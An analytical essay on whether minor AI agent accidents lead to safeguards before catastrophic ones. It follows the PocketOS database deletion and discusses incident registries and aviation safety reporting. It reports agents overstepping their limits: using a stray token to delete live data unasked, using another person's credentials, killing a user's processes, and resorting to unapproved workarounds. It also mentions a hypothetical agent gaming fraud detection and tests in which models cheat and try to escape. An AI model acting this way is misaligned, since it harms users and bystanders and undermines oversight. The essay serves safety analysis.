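# Whether costly minor AI agent failures prevent catastrophic ones

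## The question, and one incident followed through

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands or sending requests to other software, with little or no approval of each step. Companies use agents to write code and manage computer systems, and the agents sometimes cause costly accidents by deleting databases, losing files or acting on strangers' websites. Some people think these losses are useful because they will lead companies to build safe practices before trusting agents with anything that could kill people. Others think that the losses fall mostly on people who cannot fix the problem, that nobody notices them, or that companies come to treat them as normal while giving agents more work. A government that accepts the first view has less reason to act before a disaster.

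Several companies are usually involved with one agent. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds or runs a product on it, and the user, a person or firm, gives the agent its task. A third party is someone the agent harms who is neither its seller nor its customer. One company can hold two of these roles, as when a developer sells its own coding agent.

A minor failure is an agent accident that causes a real loss from which society can recover, such as the deletion of a company's database, though the same loss may put a small firm out of business. A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a safeguard. A catastrophic accident is an unintended event that causes mass casualties, or losses greater than the responsible company could pay.

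The word "unintended" limits the subject to accidents caused by reckless agents, which pursue their assigned task by means nobody approved and without checking what else their actions will affect. Much writing on AI risk instead concerns systems that might seize power on purpose. Such a system would have reason to hide its early missteps, which would leave people little to learn from.

### The PocketOS deletion

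PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool from the company Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The data sat with Railway, a cloud provider. So Anthropic was the developer, Anysphere the deployer and PocketOS the user, while the rental firms and their drivers were third parties. Railway had no part in making or selling the agent, but its systems carried out the deletion. (The labels vary: the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI accidents, has PocketOS as the deployer.)

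PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X the next day, before anyone had recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, responded for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence of events.

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system that programmers use for tests, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of disk storage, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do so it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password between programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could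 also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single deletion request, and Railway's system carried it out with no confirmation step. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers relied on. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

The backups appeared to be gone too. Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the newest copy Crane could find elsewhere was three months old.

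Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had broken the rules it was given. Crane overrates this reply by presenting it as a written confession. A model asked to explain an action composes a plausible account from the conversation, and that account may not match what caused the action. The rule quoted at length in the reply also covers only destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, so it did not cover the request to delete a Railway volume. PocketOS had its own safety rules for the project, apparently including one that told the agent never to guess. Whichever rules applied, the only safeguard against the deletion was text that the model was supposed to follow.

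### Who lost what, and who blamed whom

On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Three months of reservations and new customer accounts had vanished. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them. He expected fixing that mismatch alone to take weeks. He doesn't estimate the cost of any of this in his article.

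Railway restored the data on Sunday. Both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed that this happened within 30 minutes of Cooper getting involved, according to Leib's (2026) ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site against hardware failure and natural disasters, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Abdelwahab explained that the deletion request had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on screen. If that is right, a usable copy existed all weekend, and much of the harm came from the two days it took to reach someone who could restore it. Crane said that more than 30 hours into the incident, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

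Secondary accounts get several of these points wrong:

- Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, describes Cursor as a product that Anthropic operates. Leib calls it Railway's.
- Mallett and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in that intergovernmental body's incident monitor, both give a 30-hour outage. The figure seems to come from Crane's article, where it is the time that had passed when he wrote. By then his customers were already working again from the old backup, with large gaps, and full recovery was still a day off.
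- The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* has a three-month gap remaining after the recovery. Railway states that the customer has all its data, and Crane's own posts after the recovery mention no gap.

So the lasting loss was a weekend of disruption and a good deal of unpaid repair work, much of it done by firms that had never chosen to use an agent. The deletion was a minor failure, judged by the harm it did, but it was also a near miss, because three months of records would have been lost permanently without the offsite copy.

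Crane blamed Cursor for advertising guardrails that failed, and blamed Railway more, for a design that let one request destroy everything. He put off the question of Anthropic's share of the blame. Cooper's statement to ABC described a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread started by sungkhum, another Railway customer more bluntly blamed the incident on leaving a key to live data in a random file.

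Neither side is wholly right about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Railway offered narrower ones, limited to a single workspace or project, and Abdelwahab pointed out that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. He conceded, though, that the setup screens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the job needed. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from either of the two companies whose product had sent the request.

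### What Railway changed

Eight months earlier, Railway had introduced the right safeguard, but only for people using its website's dashboard. Railway's *Changelog #0252* (2025) announced a 48-hour delay before a deleted volume disappeared, so that a customer who had deleted it in haste could restore it. Agents usually act by sending requests through software, and those requests skipped the delay.

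Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour window to requests from software. The company cited the incident as its reason in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to rethink how customers choose a token. Cooper told ABC that the broader improvements he was discussing with Crane had been in development before the incident, so the deletion clearly led to the patch but perhaps not to much else.

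Other weaknesses remained after the patch. Well before April 2026, a customer posting as tlonny had asked in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* how to keep backups safe if someone wiped the wrong volume. In August 2026, Railway still warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. The grace period apparently covers deleting a volume but not wiping it. Railway explained this to muckenhammer-create (2026), a customer who had accidentally replaced a volume, in a reply to *Production Data Loss*. According to Railway's guide for programmers, *Public API*, the broadest token can do anything its owner can do.

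One later episode may show a safeguard working. In May 2026, a customer reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) that Railway's own agent had erased a live database. Railway's support bot answered that the agent's changes had only been waiting for review, were marked as discarded in the log, and had never taken effect.

### Five conditions

A costly failure led one company to close one hole within about a week. For a loss of this kind to help prevent a catastrophe, five things have to happen:

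1. People in a position to act see the failure.
2. Its cost reaches someone able to prevent a repeat.
3. That party learns a general lesson and does not only patch the instance.
4. The lesson also covers rare, severe failures.
5. The lesson arrives before companies trust agents with more.

The PocketOS incident was about as visible as any case could be. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views within days. But it got that attention because he chose to write about it, and a founder with nervous investors could have restored the old backup and said nothing.

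Seeing a failure is also not enough to stop it. Anthropic's staff had watched Claude Opus 4.6 do much the same thing before its release, according to the model's system card, a safety document published in February 2026. Lacking a login for the code-hosting site GitHub, the model searched an internal system, found a token, and used it despite having information showing that it belonged to someone else. In another case it shut down every process a user was running because one seemed broken. Anthropic also reported tests in which the model was more careful than its predecessor about risky operations, such as deleting data volumes. But even a lower rate of reckless acts produces accidents when customers run the model on enough tasks.

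The losses fell mostly on companies that could do little to prevent similar failures elsewhere. PocketOS could prevent a repeat on its own systems by keeping separate backups and securing its tokens. The rental firms also bore losses but could take no such steps. Railway, which could fix the problem for all its customers, lost some reputation and engineering time. There is no sign that Anysphere or Anthropic lost much from the deletion. Crane had contacted lawyers, but software contracts commonly cap a supplier's liability, and he told ABC that he was still "extremely bullish" on AI and would keep using it every day.

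Railway's 48-hour rule shows how a lesson can be too narrow. In August 2025 the company understood that people delete things by mistake, and it guarded against that. Only after another accident did it learn that any deletion should be reversible, whatever its source. Crane drew still wider lessons, calling for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens limited to particular operations, and enforcement built into the systems that agents act on instead of the instructions they read. Anthropic's own tests support him on the last point. In some tasks on graphical interfaces, Claude Opus 4.6 kept resorting to unapproved workarounds even when its instructions discouraged them. Some toolmakers have moved in the direction Crane wanted. Prisma, which makes database software, now blocks the most destructive commands from any agent it detects until a human consents.

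Some of these measures might also help with something far worse than a lost database. Narrow tokens limit what an agent can reach, whatever the stakes. The undo window helps only when someone can reverse the mistake. Data can be restored from a copy, but a chemical release or a wrong dose of medicine can't be undone. A company could therefore become very good at reversing its agents' mistakes without being any better prepared for the first one it cannot reverse.

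Railway's patch was quick measured from April 2026, but it looks slower measured from July 2025, when an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database. Meanwhile, by Crane's account, Railway had promoted a service for connecting agents to its platform the day before the April deletion.

These conditions can fail separately. Millions of people can read about an accident that harms only bystanders. A developer can bear all the losses from a failure but keep it quiet, so its competitors may repeat it. A useful lesson can come a year too late. Because the argument needs all five conditions, moderate confidence in each justifies much less confidence in the whole. For illustration, if each had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, all five would hold about a third of the time. In practice they are probably not independent, since a failure that makes the news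 is also more likely to bring losses for its developer, and that would raise the figure.

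## The argument that small failures lead to fixes, and the arguments against it

Optimists about small failures describe mechanisms that would make several of these five conditions true at once. One proposed mechanism is that dangerous failures have milder forerunners. Another is that customers and companies refuse to tolerate agents that misbehave.

### Milder failures first

In *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), a discussion among AI safety researchers, one participant could not see how people would learn to make advanced AI safe by trial and error, since even one failure might be too many. The participant guessed that others were more hopeful because they expected developers to keep the AI in a sealed environment, or other AIs to police any that went wrong. The reply, apparently from Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, argued instead that any failure that threatens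 humanity will be preceded by less catastrophic ones with the same underlying cause, and that people will notice them, understand them and fix the problem. Shah made the same argument that month in *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

The argument assumes that AI systems improve gradually, in which case their failures should get worse gradually too. In a later newsletter, Shah called the argument "quite weak" if AI instead improves in a sudden jump. He very tentatively put the chance of doom in that case at 70%. Overall, he estimated about a 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe, even without extra effort from people who work on long-term risks.

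That 90% estimate is little evidence about accidents, because in the interview Shah was considering only AI systems that pursue goals other than ours. He could hardly imagine one causing extinction without deceiving people first. Part of his reasoning applies better to reckless agents, since they have no motive to hide their early mistakes. But he also expected AI institutions to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. That reason is weaker for accidents, since a company whose agent causes a chemical release in someone else's town does not suffer the same harm as the town.

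### Trust earned in small jobs

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rely more on ordinary business incentives. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they predict that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by familiar means. They expect market forces to be the main source of that control, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense." They argue that developers and deployers should have the main responsibility for preventing accidents, with regulation to fill the gaps.

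Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system will have to perform reliably in less critical jobs long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They use the example to answer a fear about AI seizing power, but the robot is also very close to the kind of reckless agent discussed here.

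Their evidence for the gate is mixed. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting outcomes such as crime or child maltreatment. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and they attribute much of this lag to safety. But they also discuss a tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, partly because the data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool had passed the gate before its users discovered the problem on real patients.

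Even an honest trial in minor jobs can miss a failure rate that would matter at a larger scale. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 jobs without a serious mistake. At the 95% confidence level, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. If a company then gave the agent 100,000 higher-stakes jobs, it could see about 300 serious mistakes. The combined record of all of a developer's customers could rule out much lower rates, but only if the customers report their failures and the new jobs resemble the old ones. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), a later paper that Narayanan and Kapoor coauthored with others proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability has lagged.

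Narayanan and Kapoor grant several exceptions to their optimism about accidents, and they leave military AI out of the analysis entirely:

- **Races between companies.** They call races to the bottom on safety extremely common in history, and list garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. Companies in those industries could push the cost of poor safety onto others, and customers and workers found safety hard to judge. The races ended when regulation made the companies bear the cost.
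- **Very large deployers.** A careless company eventually goes out of business, but a big enough one "might take down civilization with it." Their example is an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a vast scale. They consider such concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident.
- **Escaping agents.** Even an obscure deployer could lose control of an agent that copies itself elsewhere. They treat this as a problem of misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user.

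This list omits the simplest case, in which a company of ordinary size that isn't racing competitors connects an agent to dangerous equipment and the agent makes a mistake. For that case, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the industry's safety rules and on the gate, which means withholding access until an agent has been shown to be reliable. Their argument therefore depends heavily on whether companies actually withhold access.

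They also expect that if a person has to approve every action an AI takes, the person will start approving actions without checking them, or the product will lose out to a less safe one. This prediction is in tension with their trust in markets. They prefer minimal permissions, reversible actions, and automatic cutoffs when something exceeds a safety limit, which slow the AI down less. Crane asked for similar controls after the PocketOS deletion. It is unclear whether companies will adopt these controls before or after a serious accident.

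### Disobedience that pleases the customer

A narrower version of the market argument holds that an agent that ignores instructions is a defective product, so companies will lose sales until they fix it. They will either succeed or fail publicly after a great deal of effort. Even failure would be useful, the argument goes on, because it would be hard to ignore that a rich industry could not make its agents obey.

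But customers punish only the disobedience they can detect, and mostly when it harms them soon afterward. An agent might work out how a bank's fraud detection operates and use that knowledge to get its user's payments through. The user would notice only that payments go smoothly, and may well prefer this agent to a more scrupulous one.

An agent with no hidden agenda might do the same in that example, just to finish the payment. The objection therefore also applies to agents that are merely reckless, which look fast and capable until they guess wrong. If the PocketOS agent had guessed right, it might have cleared the error and finished its task, and the company would probably never have learned that the agent had used a stray password to delete something without permission.

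The optimist can answer that wrong guesses come up often because agents do so many jobs, and that customers learn from these mistakes. That seems right for common mistakes that hurt the customer, but it doesn't help much with rare mistakes or ones that hurt somebody else.

Competition may even select for bad behavior directly. *Moloch's Bargain*, a 2025 study, examined language models under competitive pressure. According to the part of its abstract reproduced on Language Log, a linguistics blog, the models' competitive success in one setting came with a 16.3% increase in the promotion of harmful behaviors. The models misbehaved even when the researchers had told them to stay truthful. However, these findings concern what models tell an audience, so they are only weak evidence about agents that take damaging actions.

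### Superficial fixes

In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Shah predicted that several people would disagree with him about whether developers will fix the underlying issue or "apply a bandaid." He was not sure why their intuitions differed from his.

The argument that developers' fixes are only bandaids rests on how they correct a model. *Duct Tape security*, a post about language models, describes a cycle in which someone finds an unwanted behavior, the company adds it to the training examples of what not to do, and someone else finds a new input that brings bad behavior back. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar complaint. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to halt the development of the most advanced AI, argue that developers retrain a model until the behavior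 becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong. They point out that models were still flattering users in August 2025, months after widely reported cases that ended in psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with NASA's response to the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. Engineers traced the probable cause to a silver-plated wire with worn insulation, near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They could do this because they understood every part of the spacecraft, whereas nobody understands a trained model in that way.

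A reader commenting on Shah's newsletter gave the example of a popular type of image generation model that made sharp pictures but failed to produce whole classes of images. Researchers took a while to recognize how bad this was, and most of their later remedies seemed to the reader like hacks. The reply, again apparently by Shah, was that AI researchers do work this way, but only where the results don't immediately matter. Perhaps sharp pictures were what people wanted. Whether people ignore a problem should depend on how bad it would be and how strong the evidence for it is. According to the reply, companies keep using biased AI systems because the benefits exceed the harm, not because anyone thinks they have solved bias.

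This is a sensible reply, but minor and catastrophic agent accidents each meet only one of its two tests. The evidence for minor failures is overwhelming, and the losses are modest. A catastrophic accident would be terrible, but the evidence for it stays weak until something close to it happens. So Shah's reasoning implies that the failures agents have now will get quick, easy patches, which is roughly what Railway produced, and that deeper repairs will come only after a failure that is undeniable and very bad but survivable.

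A better answer for accidents is that a company can restrict what an agent can access without changing the model or knowing why it does foolish things. If a password doesn't permit deleting storage, an agent can't use it to delete storage for any reason. The Apollo comparison is therefore less damaging for reckless agents than for deceptive ones, which might look for ways around the restriction. The superficial-fix objection applies fully to retraining but less to limits on access, although someone still has to anticipate the dangerous action and the owner of each system has to block it.

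### Failures with no milder forerunner

The main objection to Shah's view in the *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* was that very capable systems may have new kinds of problems. A system trained on an approximation of what people want may behave well while it is weak, then exploit the gap between the approximation and what people actually want once it is strong. The reply was that a system working against people must at some point have learned that this was worth doing, and people could notice it learning this. Another worry was that people would misread some failures or never see them.

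The objection is strongest for deceptive AI, which may behave well until it can win. A reckless agent doesn't wait like this, but it can still fail in new ways when someone gives it access to something new. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agent safety, makes the general point that with more autonomy and access, small conceptual mistakes can become irreversible actions on whole systems. Agents that interact with each other may also fail in ways that none of them would alone.

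Whether such a failure had a precursor depends on how broadly one describes it. "The agent deleted a storage volume" has little to do with a robot arm or a medicine pump, but "the agent guessed and did not check" applies to all three. A developer who has stopped an agent from guessing is better prepared for the pump than one who has only protected storage volumes. So for reckless agents, whether small failures help prevent new kinds of failure depends partly on whether developers fix the underlying behavior.

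Training may also make failures rarer without making the worst ones less severe. People would then see fewer small accidents, trust the agent with more, and face a large failure after a long quiet period. Some philosophers go further and argue that safety work can do harm overall. If a serious failure is certain to come eventually, and more powerful systems fail more destructively, they argue, then work that postpones the first failure makes it worse. That conclusion needs very strong assumptions. It doesn't hold if people use the extra time to limit the damage a failure can do, or if they can avoid the failure altogether. But the underlying concern is reasonable, because each successful fix makes an agent look more trustworthy, and companies give more work to agents they trust.

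### Accidents that look cheap beside the benefits

Suppose agents become very useful and their safeguards catch most mistakes but not all. Accidents happen regularly, and a few kill people. After each one, the developer points out that every technology has accidents and that the benefits far outweigh the harm. The developer may be right about that system. But the safeguards also look good enough for the next, stronger system, so the developer deploys that too, and accidents that would horrify people today never seem to justify stopping.

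This story doesn't require a deceptive AI, so it applies fully to accidents. Shah himself endorsed the same kind of calculation for bias, saying in the AI Impacts interview that society was correct to keep deploying unfair systems while researchers worked on fairness. The calculation weighs the harm an accident did against the benefits of the current system, but it leaves out what the accident reveals about a worse accident to come. Companies may also stop seeing their accidents as departures from good practice, which sociologists call normalization of deviance.

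One reply is that people do not judge accidents by the death toll alone. Dozens of deaths in a single incident might cause alarm when the same number spread over a year would not. Narayanan and Kapoor note that nuclear power provoked a backlash in many countries, which is widely thought to have badly held back the technology. But Italy and Germany closed their reactors while France kept most of its own, so the size of an accident does not by itself determine the response.

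The story gives a good reason to think that companies will not withdraw useful agents after an accident. But they could keep the agents running and still add better controls, which is usually all the optimist needs.

### Shocks and what people learn from them

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI failure that alerts people to a larger danger of the same kind. People don't always use the term the same way. Some count bad behavior in a laboratory test, others count only real harm from a deployed system, and a few mean a failed attempt to take over the world. The PocketOS deletion could qualify under the second definition if it led anyone to recognize the larger danger.

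Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that warning shots will help much. They argue that laboratory tests have already caught models cheating and trying to escape, and that this drew little response. They add that an AI able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes first, so any survivable disaster would come from a much weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers might say that they needed to move faster and build AI for defense.

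That second argument is much weaker when the danger is an accident. The whole problem is then clumsy mistakes, and the same sort of system makes both the survivable ones and the disastrous ones. People can still draw the wrong lesson, as when a company blames a stray password and doesn't change the agent, but they have at least seen the right kind of failure.

Their more general doubt, that societies respond well to disasters, still holds. Before COVID, some biosecurity experts warned that poor laboratory safety could cause a pandemic, especially in research that makes viruses more dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether a laboratory leak caused COVID, but they argue that even a remote chance of it should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. They say this work was continuing largely unrestricted in August 2025. Their other example is that after the September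 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse.

These examples show governments responding to enormous shocks, whereas a single company can often fix the cause of a minor agent failure, as Railway did in about a week. The examples are more relevant where prevention needs common rules, because one sensible company isn't enough. Yudkowsky and Soares also give the best counterexample to their own argument. American aviation authorities investigate every crash exhaustively and keep fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that a warning helps people who have prepared to use it. An optimist who accepts this explanation would have to show that the AI industry has prepared.

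### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Some of this dispute concerns future systems that nobody can yet observe. The rest turns on how companies and agents behave now:

- **Do fixes generalize?** If they do, a failure at one company should become less common at others, including in slightly different forms. If companies only patch, the same mistake should keep coming back through new routes.
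- **How often does recklessness pay?** Records of agents' actions would show how many unauthorized shortcuts ended well for the user. If most did, complaints and lost sales greatly understate the problem.
- **Does access follow reliability?** One could compare the permissions that companies grant with the track record they had when they granted them. Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks when they wrote in April 2025, and they named the speed of adoption as a key thing to watch.
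- **Do severe accidents have minor forerunners?** Investigators can look back from the worst agent failures for earlier ones with the same cause. They would also need to check how many minor failures led to nothing worse, since hindsight makes almost anything look like a warning.
- **Do accidents change what companies do?** Spending on safeguards, agents' permissions and release dates should all shift after a bad failure if the optimists are right, and the shift should last after the news coverage ends.

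## Which agent failures are seen, recorded and shared

Checking almost any of these points requires a record of what agents did wrong. Few failures leave a record as complete as the PocketOS deletion did. Most failures probably happen on one person's machine, and hardly anyone else hears about them.

### From one laptop outward

Suppose a coding agent tidying up a project on a programmer's laptop mistakes a folder of results for temporary files, deletes it, and reports the task complete. The programmer may not notice for weeks, if at all. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many of the most consequential AI failures look so much like ordinary operation that people overlook them and organizations come to treat them as normal. The deleted folder fits this description well, but the paper does not estimate how often such failures happen.

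A programmer who does notice will often restore the folder from a backup and carry on. Telling a manager means admitting that the agent was running unsupervised. But in 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who leads an AI safety research group, posted on X about an agent that he had asked only to connect to another computer on his network. It went on to change the system until the computer was unusable. Unlike most users, people who work on AI safety have good reason to publicize such failures.

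The developer may still have a record, because with most commercial agents each step passes through the developer's servers, including the files the model reads, the commands it issues and the results. But people there may not recognize a mistake, since the same command can carry out a deletion the user wanted or a harmful one. The clearest sign comes later, if the user writes back to ask about a missing folder. A developer could search its logs for destructive commands followed by such complaints, and it would also know how many jobs went fine, which nobody outside can count. Noticing mistakes is hard even with a company's own agents. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its agents had taken unintended actions on real websites, one of which took two months to discover.

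Customers can also prevent the developer from seeing failures. They may switch off data sharing, and some have agreements under which the developer stores no data by default. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) found that OpenAI and Anthropic offered such agreements to approved customers. Anthropic ordinarily kept data for 30 days, so if a programmer took six weeks to notice that the folder was gone, the record would probably have been deleted. An agent that runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may never send the developer any data, so the developer would learn of the accident from a forum post, if at all.

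When developers do investigate a failure, they usually keep the results internal. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to share some of their findings, and that no outsider checks whether they analyze causes well.

### Investigations that nobody writes down

Companies tend to bring in lawyers when losses are bigger. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed 69 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others about how American companies respond to cyberattacks. US courts generally can't force a company to hand over confidential communications made to get legal advice, and they give similar protection to material it prepares because it expects a lawsuit. So after a breach, a company's lawyers often hire the technical investigators themselves, hoping the findings will be protected too. Courts don't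 always protect them, so lawyers have a reason to prefer that investigators not write their findings down.

None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to produce one. Lawyers also frequently told investigators not to recommend improvements, and routinely refused to give written findings to insurers or regulators. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that these practices may keep even the breached company from learning what went wrong. They propose protecting an investigation's working papers from lawsuits but requiring companies to disclose specific technical evidence.

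Interviews like these can't establish how widespread a practice is, and they concern attacks, not accidents. A small firm whose agent has damaged only its own files has little reason to call a lawyer. Schwarcz and colleagues report that after accidents outside computing, companies typically hire lawyers only when they have a specific legal question or expect to be in court. If companies instead handle agent accidents as cybersecurity incidents, they will be most secretive about the accidents with the most important lessons, because the reason to write nothing down gets stronger as more outsiders get hurt.

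### What reaches the public record

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) tried to collect every agent incident that became public from 2022 to September 5, 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates, which left 487 records after they merged 115 duplicates. Each record needed a retrievable source and a quotation that established the event. Another 52 leads did not meet this requirement.

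The registry separates realized harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrations that harm was possible. It also sorts events by how they came to light:

| Type of event | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that its finder disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |
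| **Total** | **487** | **184** |

The 92 failures with no attacker are the relevant ones here, but even that number is too high, because it includes physical machines that steer themselves without generative AI and cases in which a person acted on an AI's bad output. Kumar and colleagues' breakdown by level of autonomy leaves 38 accidents in which a generative system itself took the action, 34 of them harmful. That is very few for more than four years, and probably only a small fraction of what happened.

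The registry has almost no near misses, because an agent that almost deletes a database doesn't make the news. Only five of its 92 failures without an attacker harmed nobody, but that doesn't mean agent accidents nearly always do damage. The missing near misses are the cases from which a careful industry would hope to learn with the least harm.

Kumar and colleagues strongly warn against calculating failure rates from their data, because nobody knows how many jobs agents did in the same period. An index by Trout and colleagues, discussed below, compares incidents with usage but has its own problems. The number of recorded incidents also depends on who chooses to publish. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted. Realized harm occurred in 24% of those 336 records, but the share is 31% without that site and 40% without the ten largest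 sources. A record may also cover either one victim or a campaign with thousands.

Such data could easily mislead readers about how much approval prevents harm, because the mix of recorded events differs by level of autonomy. Among the same 336 records, the harmful share is 8% for agents that need approval for consequential actions and 54% for fully autonomous ones. But 23 of the 25 records on agents that need approval are demonstrations or disclosed vulnerabilities, which almost never involve harm. More than half of the 59 records on fully autonomous agents are real attacks or accidents. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalog to give every level of autonomy the same mix of events, the shares became 41% and 45%. They don't trust the adjusted figures much either, because the approval group contains so few real events.

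The registry also can't show which safeguards work. The sources for 390 of its 487 records don't reveal how the controls performed, and companies seldom announce that a control worked. Kumar and colleagues also searched only in English, and they disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Every case involves an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a customer's database because it guessed wrong.

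### The evidence an investigator needs

A public report normally establishes that an agent did something. Finding out why takes much more information, which Ezell and colleagues describe. They trace accidents to three kinds of cause: the system's design and training, the circumstances of the task, and errors in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. The PocketOS deletion plausibly had all three: Cursor didn't block it, the token gave the agent too much power, and the agent guessed wrong.

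To weigh those causes, an investigator would need:

- **Activity logs.** These hold the instructions, everything the model read, its reasoning before it acted, each command, and the workings of the software around the model.
- **System documentation and access.** The investigator needs the exact versions of the model and the product, a history of recent changes, and ideally a way to run the incident again.
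- **Information about tools.** This covers what each tool allowed, how the agent got its credentials, any errors, and the state of the tool before and after.

In the PocketOS case, no single company had all of this. Anthropic knew how it had trained the model, Anysphere knew how Cursor worked, PocketOS had the files and the token, and Railway had the record of the deletion request. The only evidence Crane could publish about why the agent acted as it did was the explanation it gave afterwards. Reasoning that a model writes before acting is better evidence, although Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always match the process that produced the action.

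Public incident databases contain almost none of this material, because they rely on news stories and voluntary submissions. Privacy is an obstacle to collecting more, because the log that would explain an accident may also contain the customer's source code, passwords and client list. Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in the initial report and giving investigators fuller ones on request. They also suggest storing logs for longer when an agent handles something risky, such as purchases.

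### How aviation gets people to confess

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountaintop, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline, United, warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. United had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, which reportedly did not know what to do with the information.

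The FAA set up a safety reporting program in 1975. The program received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The pilots' union explained that reports could not go to the FAA because it was the regulator. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976.

Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA removes names and other identifying details from reports, and the FAA may not use a report to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record a finding, but it waives the fine or license suspension if the person reported to NASA within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent, and the person had no other violation in the past five years. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes those reports on with the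 names attached.

NASA now generally gets more than 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026, a somewhat slower month, it got 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and only 260 from mechanics. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter for details before they destroy the original. NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem through this program, but it can alert people with the authority to act, and it has done so more than 8,150 times. One alert in 2023 led Los Angeles airport to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could mistake in bad weather.

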